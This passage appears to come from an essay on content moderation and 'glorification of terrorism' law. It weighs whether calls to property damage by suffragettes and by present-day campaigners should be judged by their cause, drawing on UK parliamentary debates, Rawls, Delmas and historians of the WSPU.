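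Campaigners might also cite the lack of a vote on behalf of others. Supporters of Palestine Action could say that people in Gaza have no vote in Britain, and animal rights activists could say the same of animals. Pannick's distinction depends on whether the campaigners themselves can vote, and there is good reason to keep it that way, since almost any campaign to help others would otherwise qualify.

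Pannick may not have wanted an exception. Later in the debate he said that it "really does not matter" whether a group's cause is justified, and that the law in a civilised country cannot accept violence against people and property for a cause people believe to be right. Read literally, that applies to the suffragettes too. His two remarks are consistent if he thinks that having no vote makes militancy easier to forgive but is no defence in court.

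### An exception for damage that spares people

Property damage differs from killing because an owner can replace a window and an insurer can pay for it. In the 2005 debate, Bob Marshall-Andrews, a Labour MP and barrister, offered a sentence that he thought the bill would criminalise. It called the ANC's campaign "to destroy government property" justifiable violence against a tyrannical government. Denham replied that if the sentence had been about killing civilians, the government would certainly intend to catch it. People who disagreed about South Africa could still agree that justifying the killing of civilians was worse than justifying the destruction of property.

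Rawls would not have accepted the exception as it stands. He defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Those who practise it appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the law in general. He objected to violence mainly because it injures people, which leaves some room to argue that breaking a window could qualify as civil disobedience. A woman who burns a house at night and hopes to escape fails the requirement of publicity, whether or not arson counts as violence.

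Rawls thought that kinds of resistance other than civil disobedience could be justified. He treated militant resistance separately, as the act of people who reject the whole political system as unjust. The WSPU fits neither category well, because its members burned buildings to gain a part in the system. Gearty calls them protesters "who wanted to join the status quo, not overthrow it".

Candice Delmas takes a more permissive view in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She argues that "uncivil disobedience", her term for principled law-breaking that is secret, evasive, violent or deliberately offensive, can sometimes be justified even in a fairly decent democracy. In her view, the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also require people to resist it when it treats people unfairly or leaves them in danger. She still expects those who resist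 to respect other people's interests, including their lives and bodily safety. If she is right, suffragette arson was not wrong simply because it was secret, but the danger to caretakers and servants counts heavily against it.

That danger is also the weakness of the exception, because a speaker who promises to spare people cannot control what her followers do. *Palestine Action* (Gould, 2025), an article sympathetic to both movements, quotes a note found near the Westminster Abbey bomb of June 1914: "No person was endangered by this explosion." Dozens of people were in the building, but a moderator who had only the note would have applied the exception. The exception is safer to apply to stone-throwing than to arson, and it should not cover a vague call for "further" attacks on property.

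Rawls and Delmas wrote about when people may break the law, which is a separate question from what they may say about breaking it. Someone can be wrong to think that arson is justified and still be entitled to argue that it is. A ban on all endorsement of unlawful damage would make parts of Delmas's book hard to publish. In the 2005 debate, the Conservative MP Dominic Grieve said that philosophy students often have to write essays on whether violence is ever justified. He thought the bill would catch an essay arguing that it is, though the minister shook her head.

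### Allowing advocacy and forbidding practical help

A reviewer who checks only whether a text gives practical help with an attack does not have to decide whether the cause is just. For example, the dockyard letter is a plan of attack regardless of what its sender believed.

Lord Anderson, a former independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, made a related argument in March 2026. Baroness Foster, another Northern Irish unionist, wanted to remove the emulation test for praise of currently proscribed groups. Anderson objected that the law normally makes behaviour a crime only when it is liable to harm others. He said her amendment would make it a police matter to say that the Tamil Tigers, a proscribed group, had fought bravely for their homeland.

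Anderson did not defend all advocacy, since he also suggested making more use of the existing offence of expressing support for a proscribed group. Baroness Fox had come closer to doing so in the debate on Palestine Action. She thought its members deserved punishment for attacking factories, but worried that people could go to prison just for saying they supported the group.

Supporters of Foster's amendment answered that praise itself recruits people. Lord Polak said that propagandists avoid explicit instructions and rely on "suggestion, admiration and narrative". Weir called past terrorism "the gateway drug". He said that young people with no memory of an attack are told that the attackers were martyrs, and then that whatever was right forty years ago must be right now.

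Neither peer gave figures. Denham had said in 2005 that the authorities knew relatively little about how a person becomes a suicide bomber, or what part extremist preachers play. The theory is plausible, but it is a weak basis for banning a kind of speech that also includes much ordinary history.

The WSPU's campaign suggests a better objection to a rule that bans only practical help. Breaking a window takes no expertise, so Pankhurst's listeners needed a reason and an occasion far more than advice. The simpler the method, the less such a rule can prevent. It would block a bomb manual but would let a speaker tell a crowd holding stones to throw them.

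The obvious fix is to forbid direct calls for violence or property destruction as well as practical help with them. This would allow the Hartford speech, and also Front Page unless a reviewer took it for a threat, but not the Albert Hall call to break windows. The rule would still apply regardless of the cause, and its drawback is that it would have silenced a call to action by people who could not vote. That drawback would be most serious if such calls helped women win the vote.

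### Whether suppression would have delayed the vote

Many historians think that militancy didn't help. Gearty quotes Roger Fulford, who published a history of the movement in 1957, as saying that the balance of historical opinion supported the view that attacks on property "postponed the vote". Bearman wrote in 2005 that the consensus was that militancy had not worked, citing Andrew Rosen and Brian Harrison. These claims are different, since a tactic can fail without delaying the vote.

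The votes on the Conciliation Bill are the best evidence that militancy delayed women's suffrage. In May 1911, during the WSPU's truce, the bill passed its second reading in the Commons by 167 votes. On 28 March 1912, less than four weeks after women had broken windows across the West End, MPs rejected a similar bill by 14. Anger about the windows probably changed some votes. But Irish Nationalists had also turned against the bill because they feared it would endanger Irish self-government, and a coal strike kept some Labour supporters away. The margin was so small that any one of these could have decided the result.

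MPs blamed the militants again on 11 June 1914, the day of the bomb in Westminster Abbey. According to Gearty, many said that Asquith and the Liberals would have accepted the reform if the suffragettes had not alienated them. Their claim is weak evidence, because it suited MPs to blame the women for Parliament's long failure to act.

Some historians give militancy more credit. June Purvis has argued that politicians feared militancy would resume after the war. But when Asquith announced his change of mind in March 1917, he said that nobody could now claim Parliament was yielding to violence. This suggests that he found it easier to give way once the attacks had stopped, though he might never have done so if the WSPU had not made the question so hard to ignore.

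Gearty calls the suffragettes' willingness to break the law "a vital part" of their success in becoming a moral force, and he finds it hard to believe that another generation of polite requests would have won the vote. The truce of 1910 and 1911 did not achieve much either. But he thinks the later violence damaged the wider cause, and he says it is impossible to know what would have happened without the war.

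His distinction between the early and late campaigns is the most useful one for a content rule. Suppressing the propaganda of 1912 to 1914 would have delayed the vote only if it had reduced militancy and if militancy was bringing the vote closer. It is doubtful that suppression would have reduced militancy, since the government tried hard to suppress *The Suffragette* and the attacks continued. Most of the historians Gearty cites reject the idea that militancy was bringing the vote closer. The claim that suppression would have delayed the vote is therefore weak for texts that called for arson.

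The argument that a just cause should change the verdict is much stronger for the early campaign. Christabel Pankhurst and Annie Kenney's protest of 1905 made women's suffrage a national topic. A rule against encouraging any unlawful act would have covered calls to copy that protest, which probably did help the cause, while a rule limited to damage and violence would not have covered them.

Gould is more optimistic, claiming that suppressing a just cause is likely to strengthen it in the long run. If she is right, suppression might have brought the vote sooner. Her claim is hard to test because historians know far more about suppressed movements that recovered than about those that disappeared. Anyone who defends the WSPU's right to publish has to choose between her argument and the argument that censorship would have delayed the vote.

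### What a reviewer in 1913 could not know

The Liberal Democrat spokesman in the 2005 debate said it was "an awful lot easier" to tell terrorists from freedom fighters with hindsight. The government had recently tried to make hindsight part of the law. According to a press report reposted by Islamophobia Watch as *Clarke's draft bill proposes new offence of glorification*, the first draft of the offence covered praise for terrorist acts of the past 20 years. The Home Secretary, Charles Clarke, would also have listed older events that people could not glorify. The Home Office said the list would include the attacks of 11 September 2001 but exempt the Easter Rising, the Irish rebellion of 1916.

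A minister would therefore have decided which rebels from history people could praise. The blogger Nosemonkey joked that history students who were asked whether the suffragettes' tactics were terrorist could now answer no, "because Charles Clarke says so".

The government dropped the list but kept the offence. The Lords removed glorification from the bill in January by 270 votes to 144 (Russell, 2006, *Peers throw out planned crime of 'glorifying' terror*). MPs put it back the following month by 315 to 277 (4NI, 2006, *MPs accept terrorism bill wording*). Slugger O'Toole's *Glorification of terrorism to be a criminal offence* (2006) reported that there would be no list of exempt historical events, which left the emulation test to protect historians.

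Lord Marks, a Liberal Democrat, feared that the first version of Foster's 2026 amendment would catch people who celebrated Mandela or wartime resistance fighters. According to Parallel Parliament, she met his objection by limiting it to organisations that were proscribed at the time of the statement. This would have protected praise for the WSPU.

But the list of proscribed groups is slow to reflect any change of mind. Anderson told peers that it had about 98 entries and that the government had stopped reviewing them annually in 2014. Two years later it admitted to him that at least 14 groups no longer met the legal test for a ban, and he said most of them were still on the list. A group that has given up violence needs money and determination to challenge its ban, and ministers gain little by removing it without a challenge.

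Famous examples are also a biased sample. The rebels whom MPs named in 2005 were mostly people they already admired, and many of those had won. An exception was Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the King and Parliament in 1605. *Application Of Terrorism Bill Provisions* (Opik, 2005), a motion that five MPs signed, claimed that the bill would make it an offence to celebrate his plot. This is a poor example because crowds traditionally burn his effigy on 5 November. Nobody in the debate defended a violent campaign that had failed and been forgotten, but a reviewer in 1913 could not have known whether the WSPU's campaign would end that way.

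Moderators today may judge a passage more leniently if it carries Emmeline Pankhurst's name than if an unknown campaigner wrote it. A moderator who learned about her at school may read "break them" as history, even on a leaflet for next Saturday. Some classifiers also give different results when a text identifies the speaker. Reviewers can guard against this by first judging the passage without the speaker's name or the campaign's outcome, but with its date and audience.

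Hindsight provides some legitimate evidence, such as who was hurt. But the main reason for allowing a reprint of Broken Pane is that its original audience is gone. That reason applies equally to an old anti-suffrage speech urging men to break up a WSPU meeting, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide which side was right.

For a current campaign, the cause might reasonably affect the penalty even if it does not affect the verdict. Rawls thought courts should consider that civil disobedience is conscientious and reduce or sometimes suspend the punishment. Similarly, the jurors who convicted Pankhurst in 1912 asked for clemency. A company could remove an unknown campaigner's call to break windows, tell her which sentence broke the rule, and let her keep her account and repost the rest of the speech. It should do the same for a campaigner whose cause its moderators dislike.
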